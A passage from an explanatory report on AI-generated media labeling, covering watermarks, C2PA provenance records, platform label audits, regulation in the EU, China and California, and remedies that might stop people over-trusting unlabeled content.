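The *Code of Practice* is voluntary, and model developers can sign it even if they offer no complete system. It encourages those who sign to build in watermarks and to provide a detector before release. It also requires signatories to prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata marks. For models and systems under open-source licenses, a note in the documentation is enough, because a binding prohibition could conflict with the freedom those licenses give users to modify the software.

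Companies that build on another developer's model can rely on the mark built into it and on the developer's test results, but they remain legally responsible for their own system's output. Suppose a startup fine-tunes a watermarked model to write product reviews and offers it as an app. If the fine-tuning weakens the watermark, the startup may be breaking the law even though it never meant to remove the watermark. The developer tested the model before the fine-tuning, so those tests wouldn't reveal the problem, and the startup needs to test its own version.

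The law is less clear for a hobbyist who downloads unmarked weights and runs them at home. Anyone who makes deepfakes for purely personal purposes is exempt from labeling them. It is unclear whether a hobbyist who puts together their own generator also becomes its provider, with a duty to mark its output, because the Commission's examples of people who build systems for their own use are companies and other organizations. If the hobbyist isn't a provider, an unmarked, unlabeled deepfake could reach a social media feed without anyone breaking Article 50. Other laws, such as those against fraud, would still apply.

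### Do open weights defeat marking?

The pessimistic view is that marking can't work against deliberate deceivers because they can always choose an unmarked model. Gloaguen and colleagues warned in early 2025 that if open models kept catching up with closed ones, malicious users could avoid any watermarked service without losing much quality. By July 2026, Scharff and colleagues described open models as close to the state of the art. Building marks into open models helps little, since a deceiver can use an older release or a modified copy.

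Optimists point out that a fairly small number of companies run the most popular AI services, so if those companies mark everything by default, most users will produce marked content without thinking about it. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* accepts that watermarks are a limited test of individual items, but argues that they can still show how much AI content a whole feed or platform contains. It compares this to testing wastewater, which can show how far a disease has spread in a town without identifying who has it.

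Marking output by default can work for open-weight models too. People who use an open model through a company's app should get marked output, because the company is legally required to mark it. People who download a model with a built-in watermark and run it as released, or in compressed form, will also mostly produce marked text. The pessimistic argument therefore applies most strongly to people who choose or modify their own model.

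The invented feed of 1,000 posts, with its 250 harmless and 50 deceptive AI posts, shows why both views can be right. Suppose all the harmless ones come from hosted services, and platforms label 60% of AI posts from those services. The deceptive posts come either from the same services or from unmarked open-weight models, whose output never gets a label.

| Share of deceptive posts from unmarked models | AI share of unlabeled posts | Deceptive share of unlabeled posts |
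|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 2.4% |
| Half | 16.2% | 4.2% |
| Three-quarters | 16.9% | 5.0% |
| All | 17.6% | 5.9% |

AI content makes up 30% of the whole feed, so in every row a missing label is useful evidence that a person made the post, which supports the optimistic view. Deceptive posts make up 5% of the feed, and a missing label is evidence against deception only if fewer than about three-quarters of deceptive posts come from unmarked models. Above that share, the pessimists are right, and a missing label is a slight reason for suspicion.

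The disagreement about deception therefore depends largely on how much deceptive content comes from unmarked open-weight models. Download counts don't measure this, because one person might download a model and never post anything while another might use it to make thousands of fakes. The durability experiments don't show it either, because they measure only how often detectors recognize a model's output.

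Researchers could at least put an upper limit on the share of AI fakes that come from open-weight models. They could run every major company's detector on images that fact-checkers have confirmed to be AI fakes, ideally using the original files. Fakes with a company's mark almost certainly came from a hosted service. The rest would include everything from unmarked open-weight models, along with images that had lost their marks or came from hosted services that don't add any. If only 30% of the fakes had no mark, open-weight models could account for at most about 30% of them, and the pessimistic view would look much weaker. A result of 95% would be harder to interpret, because many of those fakes could have lost their marks.

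Until someone measures this, how much a missing label should reassure a reader depends on what someone would gain by using the post to deceive. A missing label is modest evidence that an ordinary holiday picture is a real photo, but it should count for very little if the picture appears to show a bombing or a politician taking a bribe.

Readers may find it hard to keep these cases apart. As hosted services mark harmless pictures more reliably, readers become more tempted to rely on labels when judging the picture of the bombing too.

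## How many marks survive until a person sees the content?

Even a picture from a service that marks everything can reach viewers without a label, because the mark may get lost on the way or the platform may not act on it.

### How files lose their metadata

A C2PA record contains a hash, a short code calculated from the bytes of the file. If tampering or ordinary handling changes the bytes, the hash no longer matches and the record fails its check. Saving a picture in another format or compressing it again causes this even if the picture looks the same, as Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. A screenshot does not include the record at all.

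Uploading a video to a social platform can remove the record of how it was made. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora app, confirmed that the file had Content Credentials naming Sora, and posted it to eight platforms using the default settings. All eight removed the Content Credentials.

A platform can still read the record before discarding it and put its own label on the post. But a downloaded copy of the video doesn't include that label. The Spanish fact-checking organization Maldita.es (2026) warns that AI content labeled on one platform can be reposted on another without the label. If the second platform relies on metadata, it can't identify the copy as AI-generated because the first platform discarded the record.

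The C2PA standard's partial solution is to link the record to the picture through a watermark or a fingerprint of how the picture looks, and that link can survive compression. But two different pictures can have matching fingerprints, so an attacker could give a fake the record of a genuine photograph.

### Why watermarks last longer

A watermark is in the pixels, so stripping the metadata doesn't affect it. Nemecek's team tested this with Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta that hides 256 ones and zeros in a picture. The detector reads them back and reports a watermark if more than 75% are correct. On an unmarked picture, about half should match by chance. If the 256 matches are independent, 75% is eight standard deviations above that, so false alarms should be extremely rare.

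The researchers marked 500 AI images and applied three common changes to copies of each. The table shows the worst result among the 500 images for each change.

| Change to the image | Lowest share of the watermark read correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 97.3% |
| JPEG compression | 97.3% |
| 10% crop, then resizing | 90.2% |
| Simulated screenshot | 90.6% |

The detector found the watermark every time, but the test covered only one strong watermark, and the researchers applied each change separately. A picture shared online may be cropped and compressed many times, and a weaker watermark might not survive. Researchers have also shown that determined people can remove many invisible watermarks without visibly damaging the picture.

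A surviving watermark also needs a detector. When the Post ran its test in October 2025, OpenAI was putting invisible marks in Sora videos but kept the detector for internal use, so other platforms could not check for them. Access has improved since then, but in August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organization WITNESS found no dedicated public detector for seven of the 13 companies with AI generators that they examined. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognized every test image from the company's own tool.

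### How many posts got a label?

Several tests have counted the labels that people would see:

| Test | Content | Labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube | 169 posts (33%) |
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora video on eight platforms | On one platform |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos, on the same five platforms as in October | 14% on Instagram, about 33% on TikTok, about 50% on YouTube, 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |

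In the October audit, Indicator found that the best platform, Pinterest, labeled only 55% of AI images. TikTok labeled only videos made with its own AI tool. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

The Post's result looks worse, but a single clip is weak evidence of how often platforms label AI content. Meta and Pinterest had promised to use Content Credentials to label AI images, but not AI video. Only YouTube disclosed anything, and it put the label "Altered or synthetic content" in the description, where viewers had to click to find it.

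By March 2026, every platform except Instagram had improved. The simple average of the five rates was about 46%, although the mix of test content may have changed since October. Indicator found that the result depended on the generator, the platform and the upload device.

The main problem was that platforms didn't read or display existing marks. Lost marks were a small part of it, because the journalist uploaded new files straight from the generators. IPTC reported that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled everything made with OpenAI's tools, so platforms can label marked content reliably when they support the generator's format. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read the metadata but sometimes used it only internally.

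These audits probably overstate how often the content people see has a label, because they don't test copies. Suppose people upload 100 marked pictures to LinkedIn, which labels 67, and then post screenshots of 50 of them on a platform that reads only metadata. The screenshots don't carry the original metadata, so that platform labels none of them, and 67 of the 150 posts, or 45%, have a label.

All three tests also came before the EU's marking duty took effect in August 2026. Indicator's August test examined detectors rather than platform labels, so it can't show whether label coverage has risen since March.

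### How often is AI misinformation labeled?

The audits used ordinary AI content from well-known tools. The best available figure for misleading AI content comes from Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026). Fact-checkers examined random samples of posts from October 2025 on Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, X and YouTube in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The samples favored widely viewed posts, so they roughly matched what people saw on topics such as health, migration and the war in Ukraine. Of the false or misleading posts with AI-generated images or video, 16.5% had a visible label from the platform or the creator.

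In one unlabeled YouTube video, an AI-generated avatar in a white coat, named "Dr. Isabela Navarro", claimed that honey can raise testosterone in people. The video had 61,700 views, and the channel posted only AI videos of the same invented doctor.

Science Feedback's figure of 16.5% is half the rate in Indicator's audit from the same month. The gap fits the theory that people who want to deceive avoid labels, but doesn't prove it, because the two studies covered different platforms and different kinds of content. Science Feedback's published rates imply a sample of roughly 200 AI posts, which gives its figure a margin of error of about five percentage points.

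The true figure is probably lower. Fact-checkers had to recognize AI content by eye, and a label makes that easy, so nearly all the posts they missed would have been unlabeled.

In the invented feed, 30% of posts are AI-made and 5% are deceptive AI posts. If we take the 16.5% figure at face value and apply it to the deceptive posts, 83.5% of them stay unlabeled. If labels reach a third of all AI posts, they cover 10% of the feed. The chance that an unlabeled post is a deceptive AI post is then 5% × 0.835 / 0.9, or about 4.6%. A missing label should therefore reduce a reader's suspicion only slightly, from 5% to 4.6%.

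### How platforms decide what to label

YouTube has changed its approach most since the audits. Creators still have to disclose realistic AI content, but in May 2026 the company also began to detect and label it automatically. According to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*, YouTube didn't specify its methods, so it's unclear whether the system can recognize AI video that has no mark or mostly reads marks. A missing label would be much better evidence that a video isn't AI-generated in the first case.

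YouTube also made the labels easier to see, and now puts them directly below ordinary videos and on top of Shorts, its short vertical videos. Content that is animated, unrealistic or only slightly altered has its notice in the expanded description, where few people are likely to find it. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *YouTube labels AI-generated music* that YouTube extended labels to AI-generated music in October 2026.

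TikTok requires creators to label realistic content that AI generated or significantly edited, and may add labels itself. The label appears on the video. TikTok was one of the first big social apps to use the C2PA standard for labels, and Gutelle (2026) reported in July that the company was joining the standard's steering committee.

Meta labels ordinary posts when users disclose AI use or its own systems detect it. Since June 1, 2026, it has also scanned every ad on Facebook and Instagram and labeled AI-generated images and video, and advertisers can't opt out, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven platforms, one rule*. Someone scrolling through Instagram could therefore see ads that are labeled thoroughly and other posts that are labeled inconsistently, with no sign that the rules differ.

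A platform's written policy is a poor guide to how much AI content it labels. In early 2026, Science Feedback found that neither X nor LinkedIn had a dedicated policy on AI-generated content or a clear requirement to label it. Yet LinkedIn tied for first in Indicator's March audit, while Instagram, which has a detailed policy, came last.

### What happened to "Made with AI"

Platforms have a reason to be cautious, because wrong labels do harm too. In May 2024, Meta began putting "Made with AI" on posts when it found signs of AI use, including in the metadata. Photographers soon complained that the label appeared on real photographs they had only retouched. Some editing programs had recorded minor AI-assisted changes in the file, and Meta gave these pictures the same label as fully generated ones.

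In July 2024, Meta changed the wording of its AI label to "AI info". That September, it moved the label into the post's menu for content that AI had only edited. This protected photographers from an embarrassing label but made deceptive edits harder to notice. If someone used AI to change the words on a protester's sign, as in the altered picture of Greta Thunberg, the picture would count as edited and its label would be in the menu.

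Meta's 2024 rule kept the label visible on fully generated content. In early 2026, however, Science Feedback described "AI info" labels in general as visible only after users open a menu. If that is right, Meta has already identified some of the seemingly unlabeled pictures on Facebook and Instagram as AI.

YouTube instead lets creators correct a label they think is wrong. Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos* notes two exceptions, for content made with YouTube's own AI tools and for files whose C2PA metadata indicates that they are fully AI-generated. In other cases, someone trying to deceive viewers might remove a correct label. Whether YouTube trusts its detector or the creator, it will sometimes be wrong.

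### Do platforms have to show a label?

The law in China goes furthest. Since September 2025, platforms there have had to check uploaded files for hidden AI marks and add a prominent notice, with wording that depends on the evidence:

- If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the notice has to state this.
- If there is no such metadata but the user declares AI use, the notice describes the content as possibly AI-generated.
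- If there is neither, but the platform detects traces of AI, the notice describes the content as suspected to be AI-generated.

The last rule matters most for false assurance because it can apply to content whose marks are missing. Its effect depends on how well the platforms' detectors work.

Starting January 1, 2027, California is due to require large platforms to look for provenance data that follows recognized standards and make what it reveals about AI origin "conspicuously available" to users, in the words the Post quoted. Platforms must also avoid knowingly stripping that data where technically feasible. The rule directly addresses what the Post found in its test, but it can't restore provenance data lost before upload.

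Science Feedback found no EU provision that explicitly requires platforms to label AI content systematically. The Digital Services Act does require platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce systemic risks. It lists prominent marks on deepfakes as one possible measure, but platforms could try to meet the duty in other ways.

### When the marks disagree

The failures described above leave AI content unlabeled. A false record is worse because it can make AI content look like a person's work.

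Nemecek and He's team showed how this can happen without anyone breaking the cryptography. They signed each of their 500 watermarked AI images twice. One record disclosed that an AI model had made the image. The other described only an edit in a photo program and didn't mention AI, which the C2PA standard allows. Both records were validly signed, and the watermark was still in the pixels.

The researchers then submitted one of the images to the public Content Credentials checking site. The site labeled the image as AI-generated when it carried the honest record, but as edited by a human, with no mention of AI, when it carried the misleading one. The site also showed a warning that it didn't recognize the issuer, but only because the researchers had signed the records with their own certificate. A certificate from a trusted supplier would have removed that warning.

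Each check worked as its designers intended. The signature check established that nobody had altered the record since it was signed, and a watermark detector would have correctly found the AI mark, but the site didn't run one. Comparing the two results can reveal the problem:

| | AI watermark found | No AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid record that discloses AI** | AI-made, and the marks agree | AI-made, according to the record |
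| **Valid record that doesn't mention AI** | The marks contradict each other | Looks like an ordinary signed photograph |
| **No valid record** | AI-made, according to the watermark | No evidence either way |

The researchers ran both checks together on 3,500 test images and classified every one correctly, including 2,000 with contradictory marks. The test was easier than a real platform's task because they had added both marks themselves and knew which watermark to look for. A real platform would need detectors for many companies' watermarks.

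A picture's credential can contradict its watermark by accident. Someone might save an AI picture from a platform that has stripped its metadata, brighten it in an editing program, and export it with a new credential that mentions only the brightening. The program doesn't have to check for a watermark first, so an honest user can end up with a misleading credential.

The case in the right-hand cell of the middle row is harder. If the picture came from an open-weight model that adds no watermark, or if the watermark didn't survive, nothing contradicts a false record, so comparing the marks can't help. Nemecek and colleagues consider this arguably more dangerous than a visible contradiction.

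Researchers have also demonstrated attacks that copy a watermark from one picture to another, so somebody could put an AI mark on a genuine photograph. A politician who wanted to deny that the photograph was real could then cite the mark as technical evidence.

### Why a false credential can mislead more than a missing label

A false credential can mislead even a reader who knows the correct figures, while a missing label misleads mainly people who overestimate coverage. Suppose that 30% of pictures are AI-made, 20% of genuine photographs have a credential signed by the camera, and one AI picture in 1,000 has a false one. Among 100,000 pictures, 14,000 genuine photographs and 30 AI pictures would have a credential. A reader who knows these figures should be 99.8% sure that any picture with a credential is genuine, including the 30 that are AI-made.

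The same reader would be much less sure about a picture that has no AI label. At Instagram's level of coverage, there is still a 27% chance that the picture is AI-made. That is a good reason to check a shocking picture before believing it, whereas a 0.2% chance of forgery gives the reader almost no reason to check.

The reader's 99.8% confidence that a picture with a credential isn't AI-made is correct on average, but it may be far too high for the pictures that matter. Getting a false credential takes some effort, so the 30 fakes are more likely to show events such as bombings than harmless fantasy scenes. People would also have more reason to forge credentials as readers came to trust them. If one fake in 20 had a false credential, nearly 10% of the pictures with credentials would be AI-made, and readers who still assumed the old rate would underestimate the risk more than 40-fold.

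Missing labels could still cause more mistakes in total than false credentials. In this example, about 25,800 AI pictures have no label, and 30 have a false credential. Users also seldom see false credentials in a feed now, because platforms seldom show credentials. None of the eight platforms in the Post's test let users inspect the record. California's rule should make genuine camera records easier to find, but false ones will be just as easy to find unless platforms also check for a watermark.

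## What could keep people from trusting unlabeled content too much?

Labels could reach far more deceptive content than they do now, but some deceivers will always find a tool that adds no mark, or a way to remove one. The other remedies mostly try to change what people conclude when they see no label. To know whether a remedy works, researchers have to ask people about the unlabeled items afterward, but most have asked only whether people understood a label, found it helpful or believed the labeled item.

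### Credentials for genuine content

If cameras and news organizations sign genuine photographs, and platforms show viewers which ones are signed, people have something better to rely on than a missing AI label. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to sign its pictures, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. A year later, YouTube began showing a "Captured with a camera" notice on some videos, according to PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024).

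Few videos are likely to qualify for YouTube's camera notice. The creator has to film with a tool that supports a recent version of the C2PA standard and leave the sound and picture unedited. Even saving the file to a phone album that doesn't support the standard may break the record. YouTube also puts the camera notice in the expanded description, while its AI notices can appear on the video player. Viewers are therefore much more likely to see the AI notice than the camera notice that is supposed to balance it.

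Credentials have to be fairly common before they change what a missing label means. Suppose 30% of the pictures in a feed are AI-made and 14% of those are labeled, the labeling rate Indicator measured on Instagram. If *k* is the share of genuine photographs with a credential, the odds that a picture with neither a label nor a credential is AI-made are (30/70) × (1 − 0.14)/(1 − *k*).

| Genuine photographs with a credential | Chance that a picture with neither sign is AI-made |
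|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| 2% | 27% |
| 14% | 30% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 90% | 79% |

At 14%, credentials and labels are equally common, and a picture with neither is as likely to be AI-made as one picked at random from the feed. "TRUE" stamps may have removed the implied truth effect in the 2019 headline study for the same reason. Above 14%, a picture with neither is more likely to be AI-made than one picked at random.

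*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) tested how people react to these records. C2PA funded the work, and two of the five researchers were from Adobe. The researchers asked 595 people in the United States and Britain to rate nine images and videos in a mock Twitter feed. Participants then rated the same items again with an icon on each that opened a history of its origin and edits.

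The histories helped expose fakes. When they revealed that a deceptive picture combined several others, agreement with its claim fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale. In feeds where every record was in order, agreement with the claims of honest items rose by only 0.02 points, an increase that could easily be chance.

About half of the participants saw feeds in which some records had problems. An "incomplete" record was missing an edit from the file's history, and an "invalid" one had been tampered with. One honest news article scored 0.43 points lower with an incomplete record than with a sound one, and another scored 1.16 points lower with an invalid record than with a sound one. Tampering is a fair reason for doubt, but a gap in the history often has an innocent cause, such as someone using software that doesn't support the standard.

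The flawed records also seem to have increased agreement with the claims of items whose records were in order. Participants rated their agreement with those claims 0.09 points higher on average when other items in the feed had flawed records. That is about 2% of the scale, close to the spillover from AI labels in the German experiment. The statistical test appears to have treated ratings from the same person as independent, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Still, it suggests that a credential system could also produce a spillover.

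Every item in the second round had an icon, so Feng and colleagues could not measure how people judge genuine work without a credential. The other evidence on positive labels is discouraging. Adena and colleagues found that a news agency credit reduced mistaken suspicion of a real photograph by only about four percentage points. Gallegos and colleagues told some participants that a human policy expert had written an AI-generated message. These participants did not rate it significantly more accurate than those who saw an AI label or no label.

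The biggest worry about credentials is that people will start to doubt genuine work that has none. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of bystanders who film human rights abuses without any signing tool. The bottom row of the table shows that such doubt could be rational. One answer is to have someone else sign the work later. The C2PA standard allows a signer to add a record to an existing file, so a newsroom that has verified a bystander's video could vouch for it under its own name. This helps only witnesses who reach a newsroom that viewers trust.

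People can also trust credentials too much, even when the credentials aren't forged. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) notes that C2PA was not designed to determine authenticity, although some of its promoters have suggested otherwise. YouTube warns that someone could film a screen showing synthetic content. Young and colleagues add that a conventional offline camera can't provide a high-confidence record, and they want manufacturers to build secure hardware into their devices.

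### "Origin unknown" in place of silence

A platform could also put a notice such as "origin unknown" on every post that has neither a label nor a credential. This would be accurate, since "missing credentials leave origin unresolved", as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) puts it. The notice is meant for people who assume that the platform scanned the post and found no AI content, and well-informed readers would learn nothing from it.

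A label for content with no AI mark is hard to word. "Not checked" would be false if the platform had looked for marks and found none. "No AI mark found" would be true in that case, but many people would probably take it to mean that the content can be trusted. "Origin unknown" avoids both problems, though it might sound like an accusation. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, the word "incomplete" made people doubt an honest article, and one participant couldn't tell whether "invalid" meant that the item had failed a check or the check had gone wrong.

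An "origin unknown" notice would be much more common than those warnings. In the invented feed of 1,000 posts, it would appear on 845 if nobody had signed any photographs. A notice on so many posts wouldn't make any one of them stand out, so people would probably stop noticing it before they began to doubt everything.

Young and colleagues recommend that verification tools normally show the public only high-confidence results. They suggest tools might later add a "provenance cannot be asserted" result, if credentials become common enough for people to distrust content without them. Waiting until then makes sense for preventing unfair doubt, but people can start trusting unlabeled content too much far earlier, as soon as they see a few AI labels.

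A more practical version might put a notice on the AI labels themselves, such as "Other AI content may have no label". People would then read it just when they might conclude that someone is checking everything. Platforms could also use "origin unknown" only on realistic pictures of news events, where a wrong guess matters most. Both ideas still need to be tested in an experiment.

### Honest detector results

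Someone who doubts an unlabeled picture can upload it to a detector. If the detector finds nothing, they may trust the picture more, so the wording of that result is important.

The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* has three measures on this subject, and none of them requires a tool to tell users that finding no mark doesn't show human origin:

- Measure 2.1 requires companies to provide a detector for output from their own systems, generally free of charge. They may limit access to watermark detectors for ordinary text to verified experts, because the results could mislead other people.
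- Measure 2.3 requires results to be clear and easy to understand. Where feasible, the tool must also indicate whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or another technique.
- Measure 2.4 encourages companies to explain how to interpret results, but it is optional.

A regulator could still argue that a detector falls short of Measure 3.1 if its users regularly mistake "no mark found" for "human-made", because the measure treats a detector as effective only if people can understand what its results mean. But the Code sets no numerical standard for understanding, and companies can choose whether to test understanding on a panel of users. OpenAI already avoids drawing a conclusion from a negative result on its verification page, so an honest message is possible.

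The Code also creates a small new risk by requiring that users be able to download a detection result as a signed file that identifies the content, the tool and the time of the check. This would help a fact-checker prove that a picture carried an AI mark. But someone could run a fake from a model that doesn't mark its output through the detector and circulate the signed negative result as proof that the picture is real. A plain statement of the tool's limits in the file would make this harder.

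A detector can be useful even with many caveats, because a negative result still lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made. Suppose 30% of pictures are AI-made, one company's tools make a fifth of those, and its detector recognizes 95% of its own output. A negative result should lower the chance that a picture is AI-made from 30% to about 26%. If a shared detector covered companies that make 80% of AI pictures, the chance would fall to about 9%. The result could include a list of the companies checked for and a notice that the detector can't recognize output from anyone else.

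The shared detectors that the Code envisages for 2027 would make negative results more informative, but people would also be more tempted to read too much into them. If three-quarters of deceptive pictures came from tools outside the scheme, the shared detector in this example would still miss 76% of all deceptive pictures.

Young and colleagues found that combining metadata, watermarks and fingerprints can produce 60 sets of results, of which only 20 justify high confidence. They would reserve the other 40 for forensic experts. This protects the public from unreliable positive results, but if a tool shows nothing in those 40 cases, people again have to guess what the lack of a result means.

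### Published coverage

Readers can't judge what a missing label means without knowing how much AI content goes unlabeled. Platforms could measure and publish that share, which would correspond to the disclosure rates that helped people in the laboratory game by Jin and colleagues.

The Code doesn't require this. Measure 4.2 has companies test their marking and detection systems and report on performance, but they don't have to publish the results. The tests also don't measure what share of the AI images people see are labeled. A company could correctly report that its detector recognizes 99% of its own images while a platform labels only 14% of the AI images that people see.

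A useful figure would report deceptive posts separately. Platforms could give independent fact-checkers a random sample of widely viewed posts. Science Feedback checked such a sample without the platforms' help. Cutting its margin of error from five percentage points to two would take about 1,300 AI posts. Since fact-checkers can't recognize every fake, platforms could also upload test pictures from many generators, including open-weight models that don't mark their output, and count how many get a label.

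Publishing these figures might help deceivers find gaps in labeling, although they can already do so by uploading a picture and checking for a label, as journalists did in their audits. To reduce the risk, a report could give overall rates without naming the tools whose output escapes detection.

A more serious problem is that hardly anyone reads transparency reports. The figure would have to appear where people see labels, perhaps as "We label about one in six misleading AI posts". The experiments with headlines can't show whether such a figure would change trust, because Pennycook's team gave everyone in their second study the same figure, 75%.

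### More detailed labels

*Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI labels with three levels of detail. The basic label had only the words "AI-generated". The middle one also described the image and named the AI model. The longest added that the image might not accurately represent real events.

The 105 participants, nearly all undergraduates, each saw six AI images, two with each kind of label. They rated the longest label about 0.7 points clearer and 1.1 points more informative than the basic one on five-point scales. But the extra detail had no significant effect on whether they believed the images or wanted to like or share them, and even a direct warning about accuracy made no measurable difference to belief.

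An image's content mattered more than its label. Participants rated pictures of protests, police and robot troops about 0.45 points less believable than pictures of mountains, animals and portraits. This is some reassurance that people are already warier of pictures that could do more harm.

Chen and colleagues also showed each participant two real photographs without labels, but only to make the task feel more like social media, and they didn't analyze the ratings of them separately. Those ratings couldn't have shown a spillover from labels to unlabeled photographs, because the study had no comparison group without labels.

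The evidence for the EU's new icons has a similar gap. The Code doesn't mention any test of how the icons affect people's judgments of content without one. The icons distinguish "AI generated" from "AI modified", and the Code reports that versions with explicit text did better than versions without it in user tests, which covered noticeability, understanding, trust and the perceived authenticity of content.

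Extra detail could also help keep real photographs from being mistaken for fakes. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone uses AI to make a trivial change to a real photograph. The file's record then correctly shows AI use, and a crude label could make the whole photograph look fake. Showing the original picture and the edited area would let viewers see how little had changed.

### Labels that separate origin from truth

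Label wording could also help people separate whether content is authentic from whether it is true. A label might read "AI-generated image. We have not checked the caption." The second sentence would discourage people from treating the label as a judgment of the post's accuracy, and so perhaps from taking a missing label to mean the post is accurate.

Wording alone may not be enough. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told participants in both label groups that the platform was labeling images that might be AI-generated, but participants still used the labels to judge whether claims were true. However, the instructions didn't explicitly warn them against this, and the labels contained only the words "AI-Generated". An experiment could test the longer wording by showing it to half of the participants and comparing how often each half believed false captions under real photographs.

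### Labels only for misleading content

Part of the problem is that labeling harmless AI pictures can raise the share of deceptive posts among those left unlabeled. Platforms could avoid this by labeling only content that is likely to mislead. In the invented feed, that would mean five labels instead of 155, and deceptive posts would make up 4.5% of unlabeled posts instead of 5.3%. A missing label would then be slight evidence against deception.

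The same 45 deceptive posts would still have no label, though, and people might trust them more. A label that appears only on misleading content is close to a fact-check, so a missing one would more naturally suggest that a post is true. Nearly 30% of the unlabeled posts would be AI-made, which would frustrate anyone who wanted to know a post's origin whether or not it is misleading.

Someone would also have to decide what counts as misleading. Participants in the focus groups by Höltervennhoff and colleagues saw little need to label a picture of a dog or a pie, but they struggled to decide which images did need a label, and most ended up wanting one on every AI image. Half of the participants also worried about how a platform or authority would use its power over labels. However, a "misleading" label could also cover a real photograph with a false caption, to which an AI label wouldn't apply.

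Platforms could combine the two approaches, with a quiet notice for AI origin and a prominent warning for content that fact-checkers have found misleading. Pawelczyk's team hasn't reported whether "AI-generated" or "Misleading" labels produce more spillover, but its German data might already show this.

### Teaching people what labels mean

If people trust unlabeled content because they think a scanner has checked it, telling them otherwise should help. People have many misconceptions about labeling. In the focus groups, for example, some participants were surprised to learn how easily people can remove metadata.

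The Code relies largely on companies' goodwill to keep people from trusting unlabeled content too much. Companies that sign it must train relevant staff, but they are only encouraged to provide learning materials for the public. YouTube rightly explains that a missing "Captured with a camera" notice doesn't mean someone has altered the video, but it does so on a help page, where few viewers will look.

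Knowing that labels are incomplete may not stop people from relying on them. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, most participants who saw accurate labels said afterward that some AI images had gone unlabeled, yet on average this group had still used the labels to judge what was true. They may not have suspected that labels were missing while they were judging the posts. Even so, recognizing afterward that labels are incomplete may do little to help people while they scroll.

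People's ratings of their own understanding are a poor test of whether such lessons work. Participants in the experiment by Feng and colleagues first saw a short illustrated guide to the provenance icons. They later rated their understanding of how the icons worked at 4.1 out of 5, yet many seemed to confuse a flawed provenance record with a false picture.

Researchers who test such lessons also have to word their questions carefully. *UnexpectedParrots* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for flaws in study designs by running them on simulated participants. One draft survey asked how often people had encountered AI-generated content. Some simulated participants gave low answers because they doubted they could recognize it, and others gave high answers because they thought they could, so the question measured confidence as well as exposure. A lesson about unlabeled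 AI content could therefore raise people's answers without changing how they judge posts.

Teaching people to be wary of unlabeled content could also make them doubt true content, as general warnings about false news and deepfakes have done. Teaching only that a missing label is weak evidence either way might avoid this, but researchers would have to check by measuring trust in real photographs and fakes separately.

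### Which remedies have researchers tested on unlabeled items?

Of these remedies, only the "TRUE" stamps on headlines appear to have been tested directly against spillover, and that test measured willingness to share, not belief.

| Remedy | Closest evidence | Did it test the remedy on unlabeled items? |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials for genuine content | "TRUE" stamps on headlines; provenance records on images and video | Yes for headlines, no for images and video |
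| "Origin unknown" notices | Reactions to "incomplete" and "invalid" records | No |
| Honest detector results | Rules and recommendations, without an experiment | No |
| Published coverage | A laboratory game about silence | No, because the game had no AI labels |
| More detailed labels | Ratings of clarity, helpfulness and belief in labeled images | No |
| Labels that separate origin from truth | A survey that explained what the labels covered | No, because everyone who saw labels got the explanation |
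| Labels only for misleading content | "Misleading" labels in the German experiment | Partly, but without a reported comparison of the two wordings |
| Teaching | The survey that explained what the labels covered | No, because the survey had no untaught group with labels |

Researchers already know how to fill these gaps. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* measured how partial labeling changes judgments of unlabeled content. A new study could add a third group that sees the same partial labels plus one remedy, such as a coverage figure. If the remedy works, this group should trust unlabeled fakes less than the labels-only group does, without losing trust in real photographs.

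Judging by the precision of the experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues, these studies would need roughly 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a remedy that halved the spillover across all unlabeled posts, and more people to measure the effect on fakes alone. The label-detail study had 105 participants in total, enough to find out which label people considered clearest.
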